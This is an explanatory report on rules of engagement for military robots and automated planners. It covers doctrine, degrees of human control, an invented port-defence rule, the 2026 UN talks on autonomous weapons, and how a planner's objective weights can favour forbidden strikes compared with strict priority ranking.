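# Rules of engagement for operators and automated planners in military robotics

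## What rules of engagement are and how an operator supervises robots

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a military authority on when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force. They might forbid a patrol from firing warning shots, allow a warship to disable a suspect vessel, or require a senior commander's approval before a particular weapon is used. Governments generally classify the rules for real operations, so outsiders learn about their form mostly from handbooks for training and exercises.

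Cole, Drew and two colleagues, all serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009) for any country to use. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has the same aim. Under the Sanremo definition, a competent authority issues rules of engagement (ROE) to help define the circumstances and limits within which forces may pursue their objectives. Besides shooting, ROE can govern where forces position themselves and which capabilities they use. The handbook's model rules cover subjects including self-defence, aerial reconnaissance, shadowing and interference with satellites.

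Each model rule is a prohibition, a restriction or a permission. If the ROE do not mention an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. Some countries treat ROE as guidance, while others treat them as lawful commands.

### Law, policy and operational need

ROE draw on three sources, which Cole and colleagues list as the law of armed conflict (the international law that governs conduct in war), political guidance from higher authority, and the tactical considerations of the mission. The American military lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) gives much the same list, naming international law, political objectives, and the limits of the military mission. Vestner (2021) does too in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how AI may change the instruments armed forces use to prepare and run operations.

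Limits on civilian harm show how the sources combine. The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A government may set a stricter limit for a given operation. A commander might then add a further limit for a practical reason, such as keeping fire away from a road that friendly troops will need the next day. Soldiers receive all three limits as a single rule.

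Carswell observes in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent operational guidance. Armed forces use ROE to attempt that translation. Through ROE, political leaders can take lawful options away from a commander, but they cannot authorise force where the law does not. Commanders may likewise tighten the ROE for their own forces, but they cannot authorise those forces to exceed them.

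An attack can therefore break the ROE and still be lawful under the law of armed conflict, because the rule it broke was a matter of policy. Likewise, evidence that a robot followed its ROE does not show that a particular attack was proportionate, which is a separate legal question.

Operations orders, rather than ROE, assign missions and give tactical instructions. In the Sanremo wording, ROE "are not used to assign missions or tasks". The orders are based on the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve, which Vestner places in the operational plan. Subordinates can fall back on this statement when the plan no longer fits events. For example, a patrol may have to find and follow smugglers' boats in the southern sector without firing unless the crews attack. The task of finding and following the boats comes from an order, while the limit on firing comes from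 the ROE.

The distinction between ROE and orders is somewhat less clear on paper, because staffs often draft the ROE together with the operations order and attach them to it. Political leaders may also add a plain-language account of their aims, which the ROE should then reflect. But ROE and orders still serve different purposes, and orders and intent normally determine what to do first.

### Priorities and restrictions

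Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term more loosely. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues ran a simulation in which one person supervised four unmanned vehicles and received "rules of engagement" as text messages. The operator's first instructions in one mission were to search as much area as possible for new targets, give low priority to tracking known targets, and not destroy any hostile ones. By the Sanremo definition, only the last instruction is a rule of engagement, and the other two belong in an operations order. A later message made saving fuel the second priority, which is unrelated to authority to use force.

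In its experimental sense, the term ROE covers both priorities and restrictions, which doctrine mostly keeps separate. A priority sets what to pursue first, such as finding new targets before tracking known ones. A restriction forbids an action or allows it only under stated conditions. In doctrine, ROE mostly grant or limit authority to use force, so they are closer to restrictions and permissions than to priorities.

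The looser usage is understandable, because both kinds of instruction reach the operator through the same chat window and both may require a change in what the vehicles do next. But it makes obedience harder to judge. Clare and colleagues measured adherence to the ROE in four ways: the number of targets destroyed while destruction was forbidden, the share of the area covered in the first five minutes, the share of targets found in that time, and the share of time spent tracking targets later, when tracking was the priority. The last three measure how well the operator and the vehicles did a job, so a team could score high on them and still carry out a forbidden strike.

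An operator can meet a priority to a greater or lesser degree. One who finds six targets where another finds eight has served the priority less well but has not violated the ROE. A restriction, however, is either kept or broken, and good searching does not make up for a missile fired under a ban. An ROE violation is an action that a restriction in force at the time forbids, so whether an action is a violation depends on when it happens. In the simulation, a strike that was forbidden in the ninth minute was an urgent task by the sixteenth.

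Some designers of military robots build the distinction into the machine. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, describe a robot's mission as a chart of goals with constraints attached. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or in a third outcome, when the robot detects that continuing would breach a constraint. This third outcome often leads to a different next step from ordinary failure. A constraint can, for example, require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

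Brutzman and colleagues argue against relying on numerical rewards alone because, when a system adds everything up into a single score, the reward for some mission goal may outweigh the value of restraint. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the robot would detect that a breach is coming, and they acknowledge that their method assumes this ability.

### One operator, four vehicles

Supervisory control means directing machines by setting goals and approving plans instead of steering each vehicle. It is attractive because, as Clare and colleagues note, an unmanned vehicle typically needs several operators, often more than a comparable crewed vehicle would. The US Department of Defense has envisaged reversing that ratio, with one person in charge of several aircraft.

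In their simulation, the operator sits in a command centre and is responsible for a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an unmanned boat and an armed fixed-wing drone. The first three search for targets and track them, and the armed one destroys hostile targets. An automated planner, software that assigns tasks and routes to a group of vehicles, works out which vehicle could do which task, and when. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), the thesis on which the paper is based, describes the same system at greater length.

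In outline, an engagement begins when a searching vehicle detects something and an alert appears. The operator looks at the sensor information, labels the object hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority level. The planner then proposes a new schedule that takes the object into account. The operator may accept the schedule, reject it, or ask the planner to fit in a task it left out. Once the operator accepts, the planner sends the vehicles a ranked list of tasks. They divide the work by a kind of auction, in which each vehicle bids according to how much a task would improve its own plan. If the target is hostile and the schedule includes its destruction, a searching vehicle tracks it while the armed drone travels there. A window then opens on the operator's screen to request weapon-release approval, without which the system may not launch a weapon.

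Only two jobs belong to the human operator alone, identifying targets and approving launches. The operator and the automated planner share the scheduling. The operator cannot assign a task to an individual vehicle, and can only change the tasks of the group as a whole.

Under time pressure, the planner can work out routes, timings and task assignments faster than a person can, but it accounts only for the factors its designers included. When new ROE appear in the chat window, the planner does not update automatically. The operator has to read the message, decide what it implies, and either adjust the planner, if the software allows it, or work around it by adding tasks, rejecting schedules and refusing launches.

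A planner has three adjustable parts. The objective function is the formula it uses to score candidate plans. A weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts in that formula. A hard constraint is a condition that every plan must meet, whatever its score. Priorities fit naturally as weights because they express relative importance. Restrictions seem closer to hard constraints, because a planner that only gives forbidden strikes a poor score can still propose one if the rest of the plan scores well enough.

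### Three degrees of human involvement

In the four-vehicle simulation, a person must approve each attack. Two other arrangements give the person less control. In one, the machine attacks on its own unless a person who is watching stops it. In the other, a person sets the conditions beforehand (the area, the period and the kinds of target), and the machine acts within them without further approval. People often call these three arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The corresponding American labels, which Vestner takes from a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, are semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous.

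An older ten-level scale of automation, which Clare reproduces, roughly fits these arrangements. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it proceeds unless the human objects within a limited time. From level 7 upward, it acts on its own, and the levels differ in whether and when the human finds out. The time limit at level 6 matters because the right to stop an attack is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it.

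The form of supervision determines where a new rule has to take effect. Where each attack needs approval, an operator who has just learned of a ban can enforce it by refusing, even if the planner keeps proposing strikes. Where the operator instead has a veto, the attack goes ahead if they miss the message or look away at the wrong moment. Where the human only sets conditions beforehand, the rule has to be in the machine before the mission starts, and a later change helps only if somebody can still reach the machine to update it or call it back. The people involved remain bound by the rules under every arrangement. Under US policy, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* summarises it, those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so in accordance with the applicable ROE.

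A single system can combine several of these arrangements. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, each of which can have its own degree of autonomy. Their example is a Samsung sentry gun that detects targets through motion sensors but does not control its own trigger. In the four-vehicle system, the vehicles may swap tasks among themselves without asking anyone, but the operator must accept a new schedule and explicitly approve a launch. Clare and colleagues describe their operator as "on-the-loop", which fits the task swapping fairly well but understates the operator's power over the missiles.

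Approval is the strongest of the three in principle, but its value in practice depends on how the person uses it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to an international group of experts on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends exercises little or no judgment. The delegation was defending the view that good design can build judgment into a weapon, so it had a reason to play down the value of approval. It still has a point, because an operator who has lost track of which rules are in force can approve a forbidden strike as easily as a permitted one.

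## Writing rules that people and machines can apply

An operator who must approve every attack can refuse a forbidden one only if the rule makes clear what it forbids. An automated planner needs more precision, because it can't get clarification from the drafter. Many orders that an experienced officer would understand are too vague for either to apply.

In an invented example, a port's defenders are ordered to "engage hostile craft threatening the port". A ferry and a fishing fleet use the port, and an enemy has attacked before with speedboats full of explosives. The defenders have the team from the four-vehicle simulation, which consists of three search vehicles and one armed drone. A patrol boat captain would interpret the order using training, the latest briefing and a look at the harbour, none of which the automated planner has.

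To make the order usable, its drafters must decide what the force may attack, where, and for how long. They must also decide how certain the identification of a target must be, who approves an attack, how much incidental harm is tolerable, and what the system does in cases of doubt or lost contact.

### Strict and loose settings

Armed forces commonly use lists to control which targets they attack. Camilla Cooper, a Norwegian specialist in operational law, describes these lists in the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022). A target list sets out the categories forces may attack in a conflict. A restricted list covers targets that are politically or legally difficult, and a no-strike list covers places such as hospitals. Software can easily store these lists, but a person or machine still has to match the object on the screen to an entry.

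The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends a very strict target list for autonomous weapons, containing only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a contribution to talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), explains that other objects can gain and lose their military character. A civilian bus, for example, may carry soldiers but return to ordinary service before the strike. But the port's enemy could use fishing boats, which become military only through their use, so a list of warships would leave out some of the most likely attackers.

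A small zone keeps most civilian traffic out of the weapon's reach and lets the operator learn what normally moves there, but it also leaves less time to decide. A boat at 40 knots crosses a zone two nautical miles wide in three minutes. In that time the operator has to look at the image, label the boat, accept a new schedule and approve the launch, and the armed drone has to get there. A four-mile zone doubles the time but covers more of the fishing grounds.

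Cooper recommends time limits on authority to attack because a target's status can change. A bridge may be a lawful target when enemy forces are about to cross it but may not be when it is far from any fighting. If authority expires at dawn, a machine can't keep using it after the reason for it has gone. But authority may also lapse in the middle of an attack, and staff who have to renew it every few hours may start doing so without much thought.

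Rules on identification have to specify what the operator must be certain of. The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), a study of defence against small drones, distinguishes three levels. Classifying an object means determining its broad class, recognising it means determining its type, and identifying it means determining its make and model. At the port, an operator might classify an object as a small boat, recognise it as a speedboat rather than a trawler, and identify it as a particular model of speedboat. None of the three levels shows whose side the object is on, because a fisherman and an attacker may well own the same model of boat.

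If drafters write in a number instead, such as 99% accuracy, the threshold is looser than it sounds where attackers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 small boats cross the zone in a month and two of them are hostile. Software that is right 99% of the time about hostile and innocent boats alike would probably flag both hostile boats and about ten innocent ones, so only about one in six flagged boats would be hostile. With a stricter threshold, a speedboat may reach the harbour wall before anyone is sure it is hostile.

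The level of approval can depend on the risk to bystanders. In the procedure that Cooper describes, staff measure the distance from the area the weapon would affect to the nearest person or object that is not a lawful target. The shorter the distance, the more senior the officer who must decide. A senior officer sees more of the campaign and can usually consult a lawyer, but takes longer to reach and knows less about the particular boat. If only three minutes are available, requiring a call to headquarters may in effect prevent the weapon from being used.

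The law sets the maximum incidental harm allowed, and the ROE can set a lower limit. Cooper would program autonomous weapons to attack only when the expected risk to civilians is zero or very low, and to cancel if unidentified people appear within the weapon's effects radius. The machine then never has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, a judgement that Cooper leaves to commanders. This limit is sensible for a machine, but an attacker who knows about it can stay close to the ferry. If the speedboat gets through, holding fire may also cause more deaths than it prevents. A looser limit therefore needs a person to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

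When the system is in doubt or out of contact, the cautious default is to hold fire and wait for instructions. But an enemy could then keep the port's defenders from firing by jamming the radio link. A looser default lets the drone finish an attack that the operator approved before the link failed, but someone may have since withdrawn permission without the drone receiving the message. Continuing to search or track is much less dangerous, so the default can differ by action.

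The settings also affect one another. If the harbour master closes the zone to civilian boats at night, defenders can accept less certain identification there, because there are fewer innocent boats to mistake for attackers. Choosing the strictest value for every setting may leave a force unable to do its job and give its operators a reason to stretch the definitions.

### The port order, filled in

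For a single night, a reasonable version of the rule might look like this:

| Field | Setting | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Surface craft under 15 metres that the operator has labelled hostile; never the ferry or a rescue boat | Whether the craft is hostile |
| Area | Within four nautical miles of the harbour entrance, outside the ferry lane | Very little, once the chart coordinates are in the system |
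| Period | From 20:00 to 06:00, after which the authority lapses | Whether to renew it |
| Identification | Two sensors agree on the type, the operator has seen a camera image, and the crew has not answered a radio call | Whether silence means refusal or a broken radio |
| Approval | The operator, or the port commander if another vessel is within 300 metres | Whether the craft is threatening the port |
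| Incidental harm | None expected if the operator approves; the port commander may accept some, within the law | Whether the expected harm is excessive |
| Doubt or lost contact | Keep tracking, do not fire, and return after ten minutes without contact | What to do about a case that the rule did not foresee |

A machine can check the craft's length and position, the time, and the distance to other vessels, within the error of its sensors. Putting these measurements into machine-readable orders is mostly an engineering task, but the two adjectives in the original order are much harder to encode.

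"Hostile" can refer to what a craft is or to what its crew is doing. An enemy navy vessel is hostile even at anchor because it belongs to the other side. A stolen fishing boat becomes hostile when its crew attacks or intends to attack. Software that compares hull shapes may help identify the navy vessel but will do little to show whether the fishing boat is hostile. The planner treats the operator's label as a fact. If the operator labels a fisherman hostile, an attack on him will be a mistake even if it passes the area, time and distance checks.

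Calling a boat "threatening" is a prediction about what its crew will do next. Drafters could replace the word with things a sensor can measure, such as a speed above 25 knots and a course towards the harbour entrance. This test would wrongly flag a fisherman racing home ahead of a storm and miss an attacker in a slow trawler, so such measurements work better as a reason to alert the operator than as permission to fire. Cooper suggests letting a system attack people only when they are unambiguously attacking. That would remove much of the guesswork in a gunfight, but it would come too late against a boat full of explosives, which attacks by hitting its target.

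Even "engage" needs defining, since it could mean hailing the boat, disabling its engine or destroying it. The team's armed drone carries missiles, so in practice the planner's only option is to destroy the boat. If the drafters want warnings and disabling fire to come first, the defenders need another way to deliver them.

### Vestner's case for regulating AI through ROE

If ROE can hold settings like these, they might also be used to regulate military AI more generally, as Tobias Vestner argues in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

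Vestner argues that international law applies to military AI but gives no specific guidance on it, so armed forces need further rules to put the law into practice. Drawing on national and international discussions, Vestner says these rules must address ethical and political concerns as well as legal and military ones. They must be specific to each use, because software that manages health care needs different limits from an autonomous weapon. They must also be concrete enough to guide behaviour while leaving room for change as events develop.

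Vestner's next premise is that ROE already have these qualities. They combine political, military and legal considerations, and drafters can add ethical limits for a particular technology. A force can issue different ROE for different uses and write new ones for each mission. ROE also usually include a letter of authority that specifies which level of command may change which settings.

Vestner's last premise is that ROE can specify what human control of a machine involves. They can confine a system to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, and specify whether an operator must control it directly or may supervise it. They can set time checks, require the system to flag unexpected events, and require the operator to report them to a superior. They can also specify when a commander must take legal advice, or when an algorithm that has developed new features needs another legal review. Vestner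 concludes from these premises that ROE can be a core instrument for using military AI.

The breadth of ROE is an advantage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, argues that the use of modern AI in a much wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded systems is a more urgent problem than full autonomy. A treaty on fully autonomous weapons might not cover a planner that recommends targets to a human operator, whereas ROE can cover both the weapons and the planner.

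Rules of engagement can be concrete, but drafters write them for people who will fill in the gaps. Vestner notes that ordinary soldiers often receive only a simplified version on a memory card. A rule that is clear enough for a soldier reading the card may still leave an automated planner without a definition of "hostile", as in the port problem.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. There is a sound military reason for it, since an enemy who knew about the 300-metre distance in the port rule would exploit it. But secrecy also prevents voters and other governments from checking whether the ROE limit AI at all. A government could partly solve this by publishing the fields that every rule must include and classifying only their values. Outsiders would then know that each rule had a time limit, but not how long it was.

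ROE also differ between states, sometimes because states have different legal obligations. Turkey, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules protecting civilians. Vestner points to shared templates, including the Sanremo handbook and a NATO document, which help allies understand each other's rules. But two countries could fill in the same template and reach opposite answers on whether a machine may attack people, so ROE cannot by themselves set a minimum international standard.

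One objection to ROE is that commanders can loosen them overnight, using the same flexibility that Vestner counts as a strength. A letter of authority stops a junior officer from rewriting the rules, but it does not bind the people at the top, and the pressure on them to loosen rules is likely to be greatest in wartime. The law of armed conflict still limits them, but they can remove any stricter restriction with one message, including most of the numbers in the port rule.

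Vestner proposes that ROE complement and implement rules made at a higher level. These objections would defeat a proposal to replace treaties and policy with ROE, but this more modest one is persuasive, provided that the equipment lets a commander apply the settings.

### Controlling weapons with the instruments that direct soldiers

Cooper's proposal overlaps with Vestner's, but Vestner mainly wants ROE to govern how people use AI, while Cooper wants to build the existing controls into the weapon. ROE are only one of those controls, alongside target lists, levels of approval, estimates of collateral damage, and limits on time and area.

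Under this approach, a commander decides in advance which targets, places and risks are acceptable, and the weapon operates within those limits. How well this works depends on how much can change before the weapon acts. A judgement about a warship in open sea may hold for hours, but one about a boat near a busy harbour may be out of date in minutes.

A soldier can notice that a rule no longer fits the situation, but a machine generally detects only what its designers prepared it to detect. Even the instruction to cancel when unidentified people appear works only if the sensors detect them. Cooper accepts much of this, arguing that people should rely less on autonomy as the task or surroundings become more complex, and that specialists who know the system should take part in any decision to use it. Machines therefore have a narrower role than soldiers under the same rules.

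### What American policy requires

Commanders can use such limits only if designers build weapons that accept them. The main American policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, shows that the directive covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

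The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every attack. The duty to follow the applicable ROE does not determine their content, so an operator could comply fully with very loose rules.

Its design requirements are more definite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon must complete an engagement within a time that matches what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. The 2023 revision added that the geographic area must also match their intentions. At the port, a drone whose authority ends at 06:00 therefore needs some way to break off or ask for instructions at that time.

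The primer describes semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The armed drone in the simulation fits this description. Senior officials must review many weapons with more autonomy before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

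### The UN talks

A treaty could set limits that no government could loosen alone. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by its human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the emphasis on capability makes the definition very broad. A sensor in a network might count as part of a weapon system merely because it could contribute to an attack.

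According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair tried to clarify one boundary on the final day. If the people planning an attack choose a particular formation, they have determined a specific group of targets. If they give the system a category and let it decide which objects belong, the system still counts as autonomous. By this test, a system would be autonomous if it were authorised to attack any speedboat in the zone, but not if an operator had chosen three speedboats on a screen.

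Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the group's 2023 report mentioned limits on targets, area and duration. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, called on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It gave no figures, so a geographical limit of either four miles or four hundred miles could satisfy it.

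Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) said that similar restrictions were still in the draft at the start of the final session and urged states to keep them. By then, the draft no longer included an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC objected that it also lacked a ban on targeting people.

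States changed the text further before adopting it. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, the chair says that the final report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. Austria's delegate welcomes the agreement but regrets that a few delegations forced late deletions and changes. Russia's delegate argues that each state should choose its own forms of control. Turkey had already stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct control over a weapon.

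The review conference in November then had to decide whether to turn this material into a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a pro-treaty point of view. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force.

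The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because the CCW works by consensus, any state can block a binding result. The law of armed conflict still applies to these weapons, but the conference added no binding limits on their targets, area or duration, and governments continue to set those limits for their own forces.

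## Turning priorities into planner settings

An automated planner can apply a government's limits only if its designers gave it a way to represent them. In the four-vehicle simulation, the designers used one set of weights for both the mission's priorities and its ban on strikes.

That simulation ran on OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), an MIT testbed. Operators have also used the same displays to direct small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

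### Two layers and an auction

OPS-USERS divides planning between the ground and the vehicles. On the ground, the operator and a central planner decide which tasks belong in the plan. Each vehicle carries its own computer, and together these computers assign the tasks among the vehicles. Clare and colleagues justify this design on the grounds that vehicles can swap tasks without waiting for the ground station, and that the team can keep working if the radio link fails or one computer is lost.

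Under this design, a rule change reaches the vehicles only as a new task list, so a vehicle that has lost contact will keep working through a list made under the old rules. The armed drone still could not fire without approval, but a search vehicle could continue into an area that a new rule had just closed.

The vehicles auction tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). A bundle is the ordered list of tasks planned for one vehicle. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

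In the first phase, each vehicle builds its bundle of tasks. It calculates how much each task it could add would raise its plan's score, and rules out any task where that gain doesn't beat the highest bid it knows of. It then adds the task with the largest gain, bids that amount, and repeats the process until the bundle is full or nothing more fits.

In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange their bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task must also drop every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the lost task first. The vehicles then keep bidding until the assignments stop changing.

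Suppose the helicopter drone bids 8 to track a boat in a bay and then 5 to search an inlet. The search would be worth 7 if the helicopter went there first, but after the tracking it would arrive late. The unmanned boat then outbids the helicopter for the tracking with a bid of 9. The helicopter drops both tasks and can bid 7 for the inlet in the next round.

If messages can get from any vehicle to any other, the algorithm guarantees that no two vehicles end up with the same task. Whitten, Choi and colleagues report in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (2011) that, if taking on one task never makes another more valuable, the algorithm also guarantees a plan with at least half of the best possible score, and that its plans achieved more than 90% in simulations.

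Neither guarantee covers compliance with the ROE. If the scoring rewards a forbidden strike, the auction will still assign it, though to only one vehicle.

### Five goals and their weights

The original OPS-USERS planner had a fixed objective function. It maximized the number of tasks assigned, giving more weight to high-priority tasks, while limiting the time vehicles lost switching between tasks. It treated strikes like any other task. Clare reports that it kept creating strike tasks while the ROE forbade them, and operators had to cancel them by hand.

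For the experiment, the researchers added an objective function that operators could change during the mission. It has five goals:

| Goal | What the planner measures | Effect of selecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | How much unsearched area the vehicles will cover | Vehicles choose their own search routes, ignore the operator's search tasks and stop actively tracking known targets |
| Operator-created search tasks | The share of the operator's search and loiter tasks that the plan includes | Vehicles search where the operator sends them, and the armed drone circles at points the operator picks |
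| Tracking | The share of available targets that the plan assigns to a vehicle | More vehicles follow known targets |
| Destruction of hostile targets | The share of eligible hostile targets that the plan assigns for destruction | The armed drone receives strike tasks |
| Fuel | How efficiently the vehicles use fuel | Vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often |

A goal has a weight of 1.0 if the operator selects it and 0.05 if not, except for destruction, which has a weight of 0 if not selected. Clare chose these values after pilot tests to produce vehicle behaviour that would seem intuitive to operators, and chose the weight of 0 to keep the planner from planning strikes without permission.

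Operators could only switch goals on or off. The researchers decided against a sliding scale because people tend to adjust a number too little from its starting point, a bias known as anchoring. One version of the software let the operator select a single goal at a time, and another allowed any combination.

The goals measure what is in the plan, which may differ from what a commander wants done. A hostile target becomes eligible for destruction only once a search vehicle is tracking it. If there are three hostile boats and the team is tracking one, a plan to strike that boat gets the full score for destruction while the other two remain at large. An operator ordered to "destroy all hostiles" who selects only the destruction goal may therefore get plans that do little to find hostiles that are not yet being tracked.

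### Scoring three plans

A simplified weighted sum shows what the weights do. Each plan gets a score between 0 and 1 on each goal, and the planner multiplies each score by the goal's weight and adds up the results. (The real planner also has to predict how the vehicles will bid.) Take three invented plans, where C is the same as A except that it adds a strike on the only eligible target:

| Plan | Area coverage | Operator's search tasks | Tracking | Destruction | Fuel |
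|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the order "search, do not destroy", the operator selects only area coverage. Plan A earns 0.8 for coverage, 0.025 for the operator's search tasks, 0.01 for tracking, nothing for destruction and 0.025 for fuel, for a total of 0.86. The next table gives the totals for all three plans. Its first row shows what they would be if destruction had the same low weight as the other deselected goals.

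| Order and weight on destruction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Search, do not destroy", weight 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.445 | 0.91 |
| "Search, do not destroy", weight 0 | 0.86 | 0.395 | 0.86 |
| "Destroy all hostiles", weight 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The weights handle the change of priority well. When the order switches from searching to destroying, plan A falls from first place to a distant last, and B rises to the top. B beats C by only 0.01, because B's better tracking counts for slightly more than its poorer coverage. Small weights are well suited to settling near-ties like this.

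They do much worse with the ban. At a weight of 0.05, plan C wins because of its forbidden strike. It scores about 6% more than plan A, and OPS-USERS sounds an alert and flashes a button whenever it finds a plan at least 5% better than the current one. An operator flying plan A under a ban on strikes would therefore get a prompt to consider plan C, which breaks the ban. Brutzman and colleagues warned against combining everything into a single score because of this kind of problem.

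At a weight of 0, A and C tie, so the formula doesn't favor the plan that obeys the order. In practice, a strike takes flying time and fuel, which would usually put C slightly behind. But destroying the target can also free the vehicle that was tracking it to search. If that raised C's coverage from 0.80 to 0.85, C would score 0.91 and rank first again, even though the strike itself added nothing to its score.

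OPS-USERS seems to have avoided this problem, since the armed drone received strike tasks only while the operator had destruction selected. Setting the value to zero turned strikes off there, but it might not in another planner. It also doesn't protect against an operator selecting destruction by mistake, and a few participants in the experiment did destroy targets during the ban.

A designer might instead make the weight negative, so that each planned strike lowers the score. This breaks the tie in favour of A, but a plan that includes a violation can still win if its other benefits are large enough. At a weight of −0.1, a plan whose strike raised coverage to 0.95 would win by 0.91 to 0.86.

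*UMBRELLA*, a planner for robot teams published in 2026, has the same difficulty as the planner from 2010. It multiplies the completion time of each task by its priority and minimises the total. Under this formula, a low-priority task can wait, but the robots will still do it.

### Weights compared with a strict ranking

Commanders often rank their priorities. Ten minutes into the mission with changing rules, operators in the experiment received a message that ranked tracking all targets closely first, saving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. Operators cannot express that order with on/off settings, because selecting all three goals gives each a weight of 1.0.

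Removing the strike from plan B shows the effect. The resulting plan, D, tracks 90% of the targets and destroys none, while C tracks 20% and carries out its strike. With all three goals selected, C scores 1.765 and D scores 1.44. The planner would therefore recommend C, which leaves 80% of the targets untracked, although the sender of the message put tracking first and said it was important not to lose any targets.

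A strict ranking avoids this. The planner compares two plans on the top goal, moves to the second goal only if they tie on the first, and so on down the list. D beats C on tracking, so neither fuel nor destruction matters. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries arrange words in the same way.

A common way to compute such a plan is to optimise the goals in order of priority, keeping each result as a constraint on later goals. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the procedure for a single robot. The planner first finds the best result it can for the top goal. It then optimises the second goal, considering only plans that keep the first result, and continues in the same way. In the example, it would first find the best possible tracking, then the most fuel-efficient way to achieve it.

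For teams, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences*, built the ranking into the search for routes. Their planner discards a route as soon as it finds a higher-ranked one that reaches the same place at the same time. If two robots would collide, it tries constraining each in turn and plans again. In one example, a warehouse ranks human safety, delivery time and energy use, in that order. They tested the method with up to ten goals and 35 robots, and calculated that computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals. The usual alternative becomes very slow as goals multiply, because it finds every plan that no other plan beats on all goals at once, known as the Pareto front, before applying the ranking.

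Weights can imitate a strict ranking only if the gaps between them are enormous. If scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, each weight must be just over 100 times the next. With five goals, the top weight would be more than 100 million times the bottom one. In OPS-USERS, the top weight is only 20 times the bottom one. Under the search order, the three deselected goals other than destruction can together contribute up to 0.15, so a plan could cover 10 percentage points less area than another plan and still score higher.

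Choosing the gaps is also difficult because designers don't know in advance how large the costs will be. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026), the same three researchers estimated the costs from 50 random routes and used those estimates to set the weights. They compared this weighted planner with their ranked one on 15 problems, each with five robots and three goals, as they reduced the planning time from two minutes to five seconds. The ranked planner found the best plan every time, even in five seconds, while the weighted planner's success rate fell substantially as planning time decreased.

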